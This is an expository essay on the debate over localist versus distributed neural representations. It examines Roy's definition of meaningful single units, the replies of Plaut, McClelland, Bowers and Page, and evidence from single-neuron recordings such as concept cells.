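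The condition that single units mean nothing gets much of its plausibility from a weaker claim that is true. Medical Xpress' *Do brain cells need to be connected to have meaning?* (2012), a feature on Roy's theory, includes both claims. McClelland makes the weaker one, that each neuron takes part in many representations, so the activity of a single neuron does not reveal which concept is being represented. Roy says his opponents believe the stronger one, that neurons have "absolutely no meaning on a stand-alone basis".

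McClelland's claim follows from the sharing clause, at least for on-off units. If a unit is on for several entities, you can't tell from that unit alone which of them is present. Roy's version, that the unit has no content at all, does not follow. Learning that a book is in French doesn't identify the book, but it rules out many others. Similarly, the unit for Italians in Hinton's family-tree network narrows down who the person is without identifying them.

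An example that O'Reilly and Busby reproduce from an earlier textbook shows that one of the two claims can hold without the other, even for an awkward unit. Six units stand for red, green, blue, square, circle and triangle. The same four units are on for a red circle with a green square as for a red square with a green circle, so the code does not distinguish the two displays, which is the binding problem again. O'Reilly and Busby's solution is to add a single unit that is on if the display contains a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. It is on for the first display and off for the second. It also distinguishes the displays in each of the eight other pairs that produce identical patterns across the six feature units.

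The extra unit responds to three objects, and the other six units are needed to tell which one is present. But the set of objects it responds to is fixed and can be listed, and the other units don't affect it.

A unit's meaning also depends on other units in another sense. In the same feature, McClelland argues that neurons get their meaning from their connections, because the connections determine what a neuron responds to and what it activates. He says this holds even for the localist units that he and his colleagues use in their models. The unit for *time* in the interactive activation model stands for that word only because of the letter units connected to it. This dependence therefore cannot distinguish localist from distributed schemes, since both have it.

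### Thorpe's four codes

Thorpe compared several codes for coloured shapes in 1989, before he wrote the handbook entry. Olah (2023) returns to Thorpe's four types in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, an informal note on how networks store features. A local code has one unit for each combination of colour and shape. A semi-local code has one unit for each colour and one for each shape. A semi-distributed code represents each colour or shape with a combination of units. For example, units A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. A highly distributed code gives every coloured shape an arbitrary pattern over very few units. The patterns below, for three colours and three shapes, are invented to fit these descriptions.

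| Item | Local (9 units) | Semi-local (red, green, blue; circle, square, triangle) | Semi-distributed (A, B, C; D, E, F) | Highly distributed (4 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 100 000 000 | 100 100 | 101 101 | 1100 |
| Red square | 010 000 000 | 100 010 | 101 110 | 0011 |
| Red triangle | 001 000 000 | 100 001 | 101 011 | 1110 |
| Green circle | 000 100 000 | 010 100 | 110 101 | 1010 |
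| Green square | 000 010 000 | 010 010 | 110 110 | 1101 |
| Green triangle | 000 001 000 | 010 001 | 110 011 | 0101 |
| Blue circle | 000 000 100 | 001 100 | 011 101 | 0111 |
| Blue square | 000 000 010 | 001 010 | 011 110 | 0110 |
| Blue triangle | 000 000 001 | 001 001 | 011 011 | 1001 |

The next table applies both definitions, taking the nine coloured shapes as the entities and counting two as "many".

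| Code | Active units per item | Items per unit | 1986 clauses | No-meaning condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 1 | Fails both | Fails: a unit means "red circle" |
| Semi-local | 2 | 3 | Meets both | Fails: a unit means "red" |
| Semi-distributed | 4 | 6 | Meets both | Unclear: a unit means "red or green" |
| Highly distributed | 2 or 3 | 5 or 6 | Meets both | Meets it, as far as colour and shape go |

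The definitions classify the semi-local code differently. It is distributed under the 1986 clauses, but it fails the added condition because its units are as easy to interpret as units can be. Thorpe's label, "semi-local", fits his view that interpretable units are a mark of local coding.

The semi-distributed code is a harder case, partly because the example is small. With only three colours, unit A could count as a unit for "not blue", and coding colours as pairs saves no units over the semi-local scheme. With ten colours and ten shapes, the local code would need 100 units and the semi-local code 20. The semi-distributed code would need only 10, five for colour and five for shape, because five units form ten pairs. Each colour unit would then be on for four colours that share no convenient name. The highly distributed code would need only seven units, since seven units have 128 possible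 patterns.

As Olah points out, these differences affect what the rest of the network can do. Suppose a later unit adds up its weighted inputs and fires above a threshold. It can detect red things with one connection from the semi-local code. One connection is also enough with the semi-distributed code in the table, but only because B happens to be on for every colour except red, so a negative weight from B works if the threshold is slightly below zero. With ten colours coded as pairs, the later unit would need two connections. It cannot detect red things at all from the highly distributed code in the table, for the same reason that *wig* and *leg* were a problem for single-letter units. The patterns for the red circle and the red square together use each unit once, and so do those for the green circle and the green triangle. Similar sums show that the later unit cannot detect either of the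 other two colours or any of the three shapes.

The local code is the most flexible of the four. With it, a later unit can respond to red circles and green squares but not to red squares and green circles, which is impossible with the semi-local code.

This partly answers Plaut's objection, in the Medical Xpress feature, that whether scientists can make sense of a neuron is a separate question from how the system works. His objection holds for names, which matter only to the scientists. But if a single unit carries a property by itself, the next layer can use that property through a single weight, which is a fact about how the system works. Olah cautions, in the other direction, that an experimenter could also recover "red" from the local code by adding up the units for red circles, red squares and red triangles, although none of them stands for red in general.

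Page (2017), who favours localist models, would reject Thorpe's intermediate labels. In *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*, he says that his definition makes "semi-distributed" and "semi-localist" no more meaningful than "semi-pregnant". He defines a model as localist for a particular type of entity. It is localist for words, for example, if every familiar word has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. Read this way, Thorpe's semi-local code is localist for colours and for shapes, but not for coloured shapes. Page adds that a localist model may also contain distributed representations. According to *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting*, almost all representations have both localist and distributed aspects, depending on which properties of the data one considers.

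### Van Gelder's senses of "distributed"

Thorpe's labels place codes on a single scale, but Olah sees two separate strategies in them. According to LibreTexts, the philosopher Tim van Gelder had already shown in 1991 that connectionists used "distributed" in several senses.

In the first, a representation is *extended*, meaning many units represent each item. This makes a network resistant to damage, since losing one unit doesn't destroy the item. The individual units can still be interpretable. For instance, if a network used five units only for chimpanzees, each would mean "chimpanzee".

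A *coarse* code, such as the 1986 code for a dot on a plane, is also extended. Its units are less specific but still interpretable.

Van Gelder thought that both senses were too weak and preferred a third, superposition. Two items are *superposed* if the same resources represent both, whether as patterns over the same units or as associations stored in the same weights. (Later work on networks uses "superposition" more narrowly, for storing more features than there are units.) LibreTexts notes that van Gelder's superposition comes in degrees, and that ordinary feature units satisfy it. A unit for a feature helps to represent every concept that has the feature, so those concepts share the unit. This sense also allows interpretable units, and LibreTexts adds that it covers many classical theories, which describe concepts as sets of features.

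The entry *Distributed vs. local representation* lists another sense of "distributed", equipotentiality. The word usually means that any part of a representation can stand in for the whole, as a fragment of a hologram still shows the whole scene. If this were true even of single units, one unit would be enough to identify an item, which is the opposite of the condition that single units mean nothing.

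The sense closest to Thorpe's is the strong form of superposition. In his doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), van Gelder described schemes in which a single point in the space of representations stands for many contents at once. A set of weights can do this. Suppose two input units feed one output unit, which should produce 3 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for the input (1, −1). The weights 2 and 1 produce both outputs, since 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. Each weight is used for both associations, so changing either one changes both outputs.

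Even so, each weight has a description. The first is the average of the two stored answers, and the second is half the difference between them. In a network that stored several hundred associations this way, each weight would combine contributions from all of them, and a person would learn little from its description. The weights would then be meaningless for practical purposes, although van Gelder's definition doesn't require this.

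## Whether a meaningful unit is localist by definition

Thorpe and Plate used the condition that single units mean nothing to describe one kind of code. Roy built an argument about the brain on it. Roy published the argument in December 2012 as an opinion article, which Jeffrey Bowers reviewed for the journal. Bowers is the psychologist whose defence of localist coding Plaut and McClelland had attacked two years earlier. Step by step, the argument runs:

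1. A unit is localist if and only if it has "meaning and interpretation" on a stand-alone basis, so that its meaning does not depend on the activity of other units.
2. The units of a distributed code have no such meaning.
3. Recordings show that many cells do have it, from the retina to the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe that includes the hippocampus.
4. Localist representation is therefore widespread in the brain.

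The conclusion follows from the premises, but only the premise about recordings is an observation. The others define two words. A neuroscientist could accept every recording that Roy cites and still say that the cells are part of a distributed code, by using "distributed" as Hinton and colleagues did in 1986.

Roy requires only that an observer can interpret a cell without reading the others. Several cells may stand for the same concept, and one cell may respond to many things. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes a stricter definition from Bowers, under which a localist unit codes for one familiar thing, contributes directly to the representation of nothing else, and has an output that an observer can interpret. Roy drops the first two conditions, so he counts a cell in the visual cortex that responds to vertical lines as localist, although it presumably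 contributes to the representation of every object with a vertical edge.

### A property of the model and not of the units

Roy first presents the pattern clause and the sharing clause as the definition of distributed representation, then argues that they fail to separate distributed from localist schemes. His example is the interactive activation model. When the model reads TIME, four letter units represent the word, and the unit for T in first position also helps to represent *tide*, *tale* and *talk*. The letter layer therefore satisfies both clauses, yet the model is a classic localist one because all its units have labels. Roy concludes that the many-to-many relation is "a property of the model, not of the units", and that only meaning distinguishes a localist unit from a distributed one.

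This concession matters because if a layer of labelled units satisfies both clauses, the clauses do not exclude labelled units. Roy's premise that distributed codes lack meaningful units then depends entirely on the statements he quotes from Thorpe, Elman and Plate. The letter layer is another counterexample to Plate's claim that the lack of meaningful units is "equivalent" to the two clauses.

Roy could answer that the 1986 clauses were a poor definition and that later authors improved on it. His quotations show that some researchers used the word his way, but not that the networks he opposes have uninterpretable units. Hinton's family-tree network, which has units for nationality and generation, is a counterexample to that claim.

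Roy is right that sharing is not a property of a unit by itself, since it relates the unit to a collection of entities. But meaning is also a relation. Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, explains that the meaning of a neuron for an outside observer is the correlation between its response and the stimuli that cause it. The contrast between properties of the model and properties of the unit therefore does not favour his criterion over the older one.

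### Localist for letters, distributed for words

Plaut and McClelland had used the same letter layer in 2010 to argue instead that a representation is localist or distributed "only relative to a specific set of entities". The letter layer is localist relative to letters in their positions, because each has its own unit. The same layer is distributed relative to words, because each word activates several units and each unit is active for several words.

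If this is right, Roy's argument fails at its first step, which treats "localist" as a property that a unit either has or lacks. A cell that responds to faces in general is evidence of a localist code for the category "face", but it doesn't show how the brain represents a particular face.

Hinton makes the same point in his lecture slides, where "distributed" describes a relation between two types of representation, such as concepts and neurons, rather than a kind of neuron. He compares it to saying that an object is "moving". Hinton doesn't explain the comparison on the slide, but presumably the point is that motion needs a frame of reference, since a seated train passenger is moving relative to the platform but not relative to the seat.

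In the interactive activation model, the word layer, which people usually cite as the localist part, has a many-to-many relationship with letters. A T in first position excites the units for *time*, *tide*, *tale* and *talk*, and the unit for *time* receives excitation from four letters.

Plaut and McClelland report that Bowers rejects this example. He denies that the letter layer contains distributed representations of words, because a pattern of letters would then have to support much the same functions as the word's own unit, and it doesn't, since nothing in the letter layer marks TIME as a word. Plaut and McClelland answer that no level of a system has to perform the functions of every other level. For example, the retina contains all the visual information about an object in view, but the brain cannot recognise the object until a series of visual areas has reworked that information.

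Bowers reasonably worries that if a code represents whatever someone could work out from it, then the retina represents grandmothers. But Hinton and colleagues did not apply his stricter standard in 1986. They counted the single-letter code for *wig* and *leg* as distributed, although no set of weights lets a decision unit pick out those two words from it.

Defining "localist" relative to a set of entities has a drawback, because every unit is localist relative to some set. In the two-unit code B for coloured shapes, the first unit was on for the red circle and the blue square, so it is dedicated to "red circle or blue square" if that counts as an entity. The distinction between localist and distributed is useful only when there is an independent reason to care about the entities, for example because a task requires the system to tell them apart.

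Plaut and McClelland write that the brain's representations are "unlikely to be localist in nature". By their definition, a representation is localist only with respect to particular entities, so this claim is incomplete until they name the entities. From the context, they mean familiar words, faces, objects and classes of object. Their argument would not rule out cells in the visual cortex dedicated to lines at a given angle.

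Plaut and McClelland argue that a localist will find it hard to say which entities the units stand for. Their example is the piece of toast that Bowers ate on the morning of 28 February 2009. He had never seen that slice before, so he can't have recognised it using a unit for that slice. The unit would have to stand for a class. But toast varies with the bread, the baking, the slicing, the toasting and the spread, and wherever the theorist stops adding units, some further distinction will matter in some context. The theorist could instead give every past slice its own unit and use them all to recognise the next one, but Plaut and McClelland reply that knowledge spread over so many units is no longer localist.

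This is a strong argument against a theory in which each thing we recognise has a unit that recognises it. It is weaker against a mixed theory, with units for some common classes and overlapping patterns for finer distinctions. It has little effect on Roy's position, which requires only that some cells be meaningful and does not specify which entities should have them.

### Page's requirement that every familiar entity has a unit

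Page is also a localist, but his definition is relative in the same way as Plaut and McClelland's. It requires a maximally responding unit for every familiar entity of a given type, so a model of face recognition is not localist if even one familiar face lacks such a unit. A single cell that responded only to one actress would satisfy Roy's definition.

Page also does not require that people be able to interpret the unit. Its maximal response must indicate that the face is present, in whatever sense matters for the task. The unit may be a single cell, an assembly of cells, or a minicolumn, which is a narrow chain of connected neurons that runs through the layers of the cortex.

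The two definitions give different results for the six hidden units that code people in Hinton's family-tree network. Roy would count the nationality unit as localist. On Page's definition, the layer is not localist for people, because there are 24 people and only six units. It may not be localist for nationalities either, because a unit that is on for one nationality and off for the other leaves the second without a unit of its own.

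Page also distinguishes what a unit represents from what an observer can learn from it. He imagines a cell that represents his great-aunt. It would respond fairly strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, but not to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. An observer could therefore use the cell to tell the grandmother from the wrestler, even though it represents neither. Roy's account of meaning as correlation with stimuli does not obviously allow for this distinction.

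Page's definition concerns one type of entity at a time, so he can accept distributed representations elsewhere in a model. *Localist but distributed representations* (Grossberg, 2019) gives examples of localist models that include them. Roy's definition allows this combination only if some units are meaningful and others are not. Page does reject "thoroughgoing distributed representation", the view that models neither need localist units nor benefit from them.

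The disagreement here is about more than terminology. Page thinks modellers have good reason to include localist units, while Plaut and McClelland want training to determine the representations. In a 2000 reply to Page, they complain that localist modelling seems to allow too much flexibility. They cite his account of age-of-acquisition effects, the advantage people show for words they learned early, in which he described a localist system with three new assumptions. This complaint can be tested by checking whether the system predicts anything that Page did not design it to explain.

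### The exchange of December 2012

Medical Xpress published its feature on Roy's article the day the article appeared, with long comments by Plaut and McClelland. Roy answered the comments point by point on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. Roy (2012) announced the article and his answers on the comp-neuro mailing list, and offered to set up a separate list if enough people wanted to discuss them.

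Plaut objected that Roy had replaced the question of how the system works with the question of whether a scientist can make sense of a neuron. In *Response to Plaut and McClelland in the Phys.org story*, Roy asks in return whether finding out how the system works doesn't depend on making sense of single neurons. Perhaps it does, but that makes interpretation part of the scientist's method, not the brain's mechanism. Roy could instead have pointed out that when one unit carries a property, a later layer can use that property through a single weight. Plaut's distinction is right, but it does not make single units irrelevant.

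Plaut's other main objection was that nobody could prove Roy wrong, because Roy never specified what counts as a coherent meaning. Roy replied that he had used the standard definition from cognitive science, and that the alternative limits the term, because a unit has no stand-alone meaning if its meaning depends on other units. So a cell that nobody could interpret without reading other cells would, in principle, be evidence against his claim.

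His treatment of examples leaves little room for such a cell. Plaut mentioned a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston and also to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, and asked whether the two women were supposed to be the same concept. Roy answered that the neuron could be a cell for *Friends*, and that cells for categories have meaning too. He added that another reported Aniston cell did not respond to Kudrow.

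Shankar-K, the reader who had complained that no finding could refute distributed representation, proposed a harder case in the comments, in which the unit for the letter T also became active at the smell of an orange. Roy replied that such "conjunctive" cells also have stand-alone meaning, and cited hippocampal cells that respond best to a particular combination of place and odour. But a cell that needs both a place and an odour has a narrower meaning than a cell for the place alone, whereas Shankar-K's unit has an ambiguous meaning, because it responds to either the letter or the smell and its activity does not show which is present.

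The problem is how much Roy counts as a meaning. In a network without feedback, the input determines each unit's activity, so one can always list the inputs that turn a given unit on without looking at other units. If such a list is enough for meaning, every unit in every such network has meaning. There would then be no distributed codes in Roy's sense, even in the models he argues against. If the inputs on the list must also belong together, Roy has to say how, and cells with mixed responses become possible evidence against him. Plaut's charge is therefore fair on a broad reading of "meaning", but a stricter reading would answer it.

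McClelland's central objection was that neurons get their meaning from their connections. He said that a picture of Saddam Hussein brings his crimes to mind because a neuron that responds to the picture, together with many others, helps to activate the neurons that represent such crimes. Roy agreed that connections hold knowledge but claimed that neurons integrate it, and so have "additional knowledge that does not exist in the connections".

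This cannot be literally true of artificial units. Incoming activities and weights determine a unit's response, so two units with the same incoming weights from the same sources always respond alike. The unit's activity adds information about the current input, which the weights do not contain. If that is all Roy means, he and McClelland agree.

By 2017 their views were even closer. McClelland had distinguished what a neuron means to an outside observer from what it means to the person whose brain contains it, and Roy now made the same distinction. In his example, seeing a robin makes a neuron for robins fire, which activates the neurons for "bird" and "animal", and for what birds and animals are like. Roy writes that the meaning of "robin" inside the brain is the whole body of knowledge that these cells activate. But if that meaning consists of the activity of many cells, it is not the stand-alone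 meaning of any one cell.

The exchange also covered an empirical question, whether concepts have dedicated neurons. McClelland described encountering a new kind of bread, baked in thin sheets with sesame and cardamom seeds. He would immediately understand a lot about it from what he knew about other breads and the seeds. He asked why, if he can do this without a dedicated neuron, we should suppose that even a familiar concept has one. Roy pointed to cells that respond to faces, houses and animals. When asked whether each phase of each person we know has its own representation, he said that this needs more research. The cells he cited show that a brain can form cells for some categories, but not that it forms one for every concept or that recognition depends on them.

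### Place cells and the meaning of "stand-alone"

McClelland gave the example of place cells, the location-specific cells of the hippocampus, and said that one such cell can "represent very different places in different environments". Roy replied that if the cell represents places, it has meaning, which is a localist idea. McClelland then commented under Roy's reply that "represent" had been an error. He wrote that the cell's preferred place changes with the environment, so one can interpret the cell only in context. In his view, it takes part in representing several locations but does not represent any of them by itself.

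Roy answered that a cell's meaning can depend on context without depending on other cells. He wrote that nothing in the definition of a localist cell prevents its meaning from changing.

A small example shows what each side has right. Suppose that a rat spends equal amounts of time in each corner of two square boxes, and that one cell fires only in the north-east corner of the first box and the south-west corner of the second. If the experimenter knows which box the rat is in, the cell gives an average of 0.81 bits of information about the rat's corner, and when the cell fires it identifies the corner exactly. If the experimenter doesn't know the box, the average falls to 0.31 bits, and firing leaves two corners possible. The cell gives no information about the box, because it fires equally often in both.

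The experimenter can see which box the rat is in, and so never has to record from another cell. Neurons elsewhere in the rat's brain can't look at the box, so a neuron that should respond only in the north-east corner of the first box has to rely on other cells to identify the box. Shankar-K made this argument against Roy, writing that some other cell has to tell the two environments apart and that the meaning of the place cell is conditional on that cell. Roy told him to look at the literature and ask whether anyone reads other cells to interpret a place cell. That answer settles what researchers do but not what the brain does, a distinction Plaut had drawn at the start.

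Shankar-K added that the same cells can also mark time. When a rat stays in one spot, for instance while running on a treadmill, cells that code for place during navigation fire at different moments after the start of the trial. Roy accepted this as well, replying that the brain reuses its circuits and that the cell has a standalone meaning in each use. Shankar-K ended by suggesting that they might disagree only about the meaning of the word "standalone", and Roy referred him to the discussion of one experiment in his own article.

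In that experiment, Moran Cerf and colleagues recorded from four neurons in each patient, each selective for a different picture. The patient saw two of the pictures overlaid, and the firing of the neurons made one or the other clearer. Roy argues that a neuron for Jennifer Aniston would have had the same meaning if the other three had responded to a building or a snake. But the researchers had limited the game to four known pictures before it began, just as the experimenters supplied the identity of the box in the example of the rat. McClelland objected that a neuron can respond to one of four things without having a meaning equivalent to that thing.

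Shankar-K was half right. McClelland and Roy agree about when a place cell fires, so whether to call it localist is a matter of words. But whether the brain must combine it with other cells to locate the animal is a question about mechanism, which an experimenter could investigate by looking for neurons that respond to a place in only one environment and finding out which inputs they need.

### Roy's later claims

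Two weeks after the article appeared, Roman Poznanski, who edited the *Journal of Integrative Neuroscience*, joined the debate on the comp-neuro list and sided partly with McClelland. In *A New theory for constructionist attempts at reverse-engineering the brain?*, Poznanski (2012) accepts that firing rates may be enough to interpret sensory and motor cells. In the medial temporal lobe, he writes, the firing rate alone does not distinguish well between pictures, and he suspects that researchers took the idea of a grandmother cell from the simpler cases. He also asks whether a localist representation might consist of electrical patterns inside and between neurons. That use of "localist" would abandon Roy's criterion, because interactions between neurons do not belong to any single neuron.

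Roy made stronger claims in his later articles. In 2013 he wrote that he had already shown that localist cells have meaning and did not need to return to the question. Roy (2015), in *On Findings of Category and Other Concept Cells in the Brain*, argues that the theory of distributed representation cannot explain cells for categories. The theory can explain them under the 1986 definition, since a distributed code for individual people may well include a unit for their nationality.

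By 2017 Roy was claiming that there is no evidence for distributed representation anywhere in the brain. He starts from a 1995 theory by McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly. In Roy's summary, the hippocampus stores single episodes in sparse patterns, in which few cells are active, while the cortex learns general knowledge in dense patterns, in which many are. Roy infers that only dense codes count as distributed. He then cites a 2015 review by Panzeri and colleagues, who found that a small subset of neurons carries essentially all the information in a recorded population. From this he concludes that nobody has found a dense code.

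Roy repeated the claim on the comp-neuro list in a post titled *On the existence of a purely abstract cognitive system in the brain*, writing that for McClelland the dense form "is the only form that counts". Nobody replied in that thread, but McClelland had already contradicted the claim in 2012, when he told Medical Xpress that "the principles of distributed representation apply" even to the sparse patterns of the medial temporal lobe. He and Plaut had also treated distributed codes as varying in density, and had distinguished density from "perplexity", the degree to which the things that activate a neuron are unrelated.

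A dense code can have interpretable units. The four-unit version of code A for coloured shapes is dense, since half of its units are active for every item, yet each unit stands for a colour or a shape. This code is distributed by Roy's test of density but localist by his test of meaning.

The review does not establish his conclusion either. If a few neurons can distinguish many stimuli, they probably do so in combination. Ten on-off neurons that each respond to one stimulus can identify only ten stimuli, though graded responses would allow more. A small group of neurons can therefore be informative and still use a distributed code.

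Roy's 2017 article also explicitly allows a group of dedicated cells to count as localist, and its main example is the cortical column. In the visual cortex, the cells in one orientation column respond best to lines at the same angle but prefer different widths and lengths. Roy therefore considers the column a dedicated representation of that angle, which is a fair description. The same cells may also form a distributed code for particular lines, each with its own angle, width and length. The two descriptions are compatible, and in 2018 Roy and four co-editors published *Representation in the Brain*, a collection with one section for each kind of representation.

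Roy's best argument for the columns does not depend on definitions. He writes that a part of the brain that receives a dense pattern has to decode it to identify which concept is present. If every stage of vision worked this way, the brain would need millions of decoders, and vision would be slow. Cells that each stand for an explicit feature would avoid the problem.

However, some codes are harder to decode than others. A single threshold unit can detect a colour in Thorpe's semi-distributed code, but the brain would need at least one more layer to detect it in the highly distributed code of the earlier table. Roy's argument from speed therefore counts against codes in which a single unit can't detect the properties the next stage needs, and much less against codes that only spread those properties over several cells.

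## How to tell whether one unit stands for one concept

Both sides of this dispute cite recordings, but no recording shows directly that a cell stands for something. An experimenter presents a limited number of stimuli and finds a cell that responds to one of them, say a face. Anyone who concludes that the cell stands for that face assumes that it would not have responded to any face that wasn't shown, and that it responded to the face and not to some feature the face happened to have. Some theories also require that the brain or network use the cell to recognise the face.

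### One cell in 850

In 1992 Young and Yamane showed monkeys 27 faces while recording from 850 neurons in their temporal lobes. One neuron responded strongly to one face and weakly to another. Plaut and McClelland give two reasons to doubt that this neuron stands for the first face. It may have responded to part of the face, perhaps the hairline, that was distinctive within the set but common outside it. The second reason is that a localist must also explain the other 849 neurons. A localist can say that they stand for faces missing from the set, but then the selective neuron might have responded to some of those faces too.

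The localist reply also implies that the monkeys knew a surprisingly large number of faces. Suppose each of the 850 neurons stood for one face, and the monkeys knew *F* faces, each represented by the same number of neurons. About 850 × 27 / *F* neurons should then have responded to one of the 27 faces in the set. Only one did, which makes *F* about 23,000, far more faces than a laboratory monkey is likely to know. Either most of the neurons did something else, or the 27 faces were unfamiliar and the calculation doesn't apply.

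Human recordings have the same weakness. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers make them. Surgeons implant electrodes in some patients with epilepsy to find where the seizures start, and thin wires at the tips record individual neurons. The patient sees about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and relatives, each six times for one second. On average, the neurons respond to between 1 and 3 per cent of the pictures. The best-known neuron responded to seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston and none of 80 others.

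Researchers estimated from such data that each neuron in the medial temporal lobe responds to between 50 and 150 different people or objects. Such a neuron could still seem to respond to only one in an experiment. Suppose a person knows 20,000 things and the neuron responds to 100 of them. If the experimenter shows the person 100 of the 20,000 at random, the neuron has a 61 per cent chance of responding to none, a 30 per cent chance of responding to exactly one and a 9 per cent chance of responding to more. About three-quarters of the neurons that respond at all will therefore respond to only one of the things shown.

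Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli a neuron is estimated to respond to might all be pictures of the same person. Plaut and McClelland answered that the estimate concerns distinct stimuli, and that a neuron responds to between 0.2 and 1 per cent of them. If each thing made up 0.2 per cent of the stimuli, there could be only 500 things.

Rey and colleagues treat the estimate as an upper bound. Experimenters choose pictures that matter to the patient, which makes responses more likely, and with 100 pictures they cannot measure a response rate below 1 per cent. They also miss neurons that respond only to pictures outside the set. Rey and colleagues put the number of neurons that represent one concept at under a million, and Plaut and McClelland put it at about two million. Either number rules out a single cell per concept, but a localist who allows many copies of each cell can accept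 either.

Larger picture sets help, but they do not remove the problem. In *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) tested 674 monkey neurons on 806 photographs each. They note that the selectivity values still depended on the size of the sample.

### Responding to a thing and coding for it

Bowers argues that a neuron can respond to many things and still code for only one. In the interactive activation model, for example, the input BLUR partly activates the unit for *blue*, but that unit still codes only for *blue*. Plaut and McClelland object that he never defines "codes for". They suggest he means that a unit codes for a word if the network's knowledge of the word is in that unit's connections, but recordings of activity can't show where that knowledge is.

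Under Page's definition, a localist unit responds most strongly to its own entity but may respond more weakly to other things. Page used a simulation to show how misleading these weaker responses can be. His network has one unit for each of 110 pictures of faces, and each picture is a list of 50 numbers. Each unit's weights copy the numbers for its own face. Its input is 2 minus the distance between those numbers and the ones for the current face, plus some noise. The units compete, and the first to reach an activity of 1 identifies the face. In Page's tests, the network identified every face correctly.

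Page compared this network with 14 face-selective neurons that Abbott, Rolls and Tovee had recorded in monkeys. In 1996 they had estimated that *N* such neurons could distinguish about 3 × 2^(0.4*N*) faces with 50 per cent accuracy, or 48 faces for ten neurons and 768 for twenty. They concluded that the code was "truly distributed", because with dedicated cells the number of faces should grow only in proportion to the number of cells.

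Page sampled up to 14 of his own units, always leaving out the unit for the face being shown, and found the same exponential growth. Each unit added between 0.23 and 0.4 bits of information, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 for the monkey neurons. A unit for one face responds more to similar faces than to dissimilar ones, so its weaker responses also help to identify other faces.

The simulation shows only that a small sample of the monkey neurons would look much the same whether the code was localist or distributed. Measures of sparseness also fail to distinguish the two. Rolls and Treves take values above about 0.6 on their index as a sign of a very distributed code, but Page's localist network scored 0.85.

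A better test is to start from a cell's preferred stimulus and change it gradually. Page's favourite evidence comes from a 1994 study in which Sakai, Naya and Miyashita trained monkeys to associate pairs of visual patterns and found cells that preferred the patterns of a learned pair to other patterns. When the experimenters altered the patterns step by step, the responses fell, as if each cell were tuned to exactly what the monkey had learned. Plaut and McClelland found this kind of systematic variation missing from the work on faces. Page says that localist models predict the result and thoroughly distributed ones do not. The evidence still comes from a few cells and from patterns in a laboratory task.

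### One category or a list

The cells that Roy counts as meaningful include a human neuron that responded to a spider and a snake but not to other animals. It may stand for "animals that people fear", or it may just happen to respond to those two pictures. A set of 100 pictures contains 4,950 possible pairs, and an inventive observer could find something in common for many of them, so a label chosen after seeing the responses is weak evidence that the neuron stands for that concept.

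Correctly predicting a neuron's responses to new stimuli is better evidence that it stands for a concept than finding a name for the stimuli already tested. If the neuron stands for feared animals, it should respond to a scorpion but not to a rabbit, neither of which the experimenter used to choose the category. A list of the stimuli that activated it gives no basis for predicting its response to either animal. Researchers already run this kind of test for individual people. Roy quotes a report of a neuron that responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, but more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. The pictures and the two forms of the name have little in common except the person, so this neuron is better evidence for an abstract unit than the spider-and-snake neuron.

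A neuron that responds to associated people can also appear to represent a category. Rey and colleagues describe a neuron that responded to Prince William and to Kate Middleton four weeks before their wedding, and others report a neuron for Luke Skywalker and Yoda. Such neurons can respond when a patient only imagines a picture. The Aniston neuron might therefore have also responded to Lisa Kudrow because she reminded the patient of Aniston, rather than because, as Roy suggested, the neuron stood for *Friends*. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the neuron did not respond to Aniston standing beside Brad Pitt, which neither explanation accounts for without further assumptions.

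Errors in processing the signal could make one neuron appear to respond to several things. Each wire picks up several neurons, and software separates them by the shapes of their electrical pulses. In one recording that Rey and colleagues describe, a neuron responded to Vladimir Putin and another on the same wire responded to the Taj Mahal. If the software had merged them, they would have looked like one neuron that responded to two unrelated things. Neighbouring neurons typically respond to unrelated things, so this kind of error is a less likely explanation when a neuron appears to respond to two related things, such as a spider and a snake.

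Stimuli that look like a list to an experimenter may also form a category for the animal. Roy cites evidence that single neurons can encode membership in arbitrary groups that monkeys have learned. He counts all cells for categories as grandmother cells, because a category is an abstract concept. A commenter named Max on Bowers's blog objects that a grandmother is one particular person, so a cell for a category is by definition not a grandmother cell. Bowers replies that researchers have found selective neurons at different levels, from hands in general to one actress. But localists still have to specify which levels get their own units.

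### Toast, tulips and misspelled words

Plaut and McClelland use the example of Bowers's breakfast toast to argue that a localist has no principled place to stop adding units. They made an earlier version of this argument, about learning, in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations* (2000). There they point out that a localist network needs a rule for deciding when an input differs enough from everything familiar to require a new unit. The type of network that Page favoured has a "vigilance" parameter for this, but they report that it needs very careful tuning, often to suit the particular training set.

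A code that gives each concept its own unit requires a yes-or-no decision about when to add a new one. It must settle whether a reader who comes across the misspelling ANTARTICA needs a new unit for it, and whether a Wendy's restaurant where the salad bar is not opposite the queue needs a new subcategory. A distributed code avoids this decision. The misspelled word produces a pattern that largely overlaps with the pattern for the correct spelling, and learning can separate the two as far as the difference matters.

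In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers answers that his theory requires units only for classes of familiar things. McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip on his dining table only if he can tell that tulip from others. Otherwise, a unit for tulips in general may be enough, and this tulip's distinctive look may come from other active neurons throughout the visual system.

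In a 2017 study, Chang and Tsao found that about 200 monkey neurons jointly coded human faces along 50 dimensions, and concluded that single cells do not encode individual faces. Bowers objects that the monkeys did not know those people, so no localist would have expected the monkeys to have cells for them.

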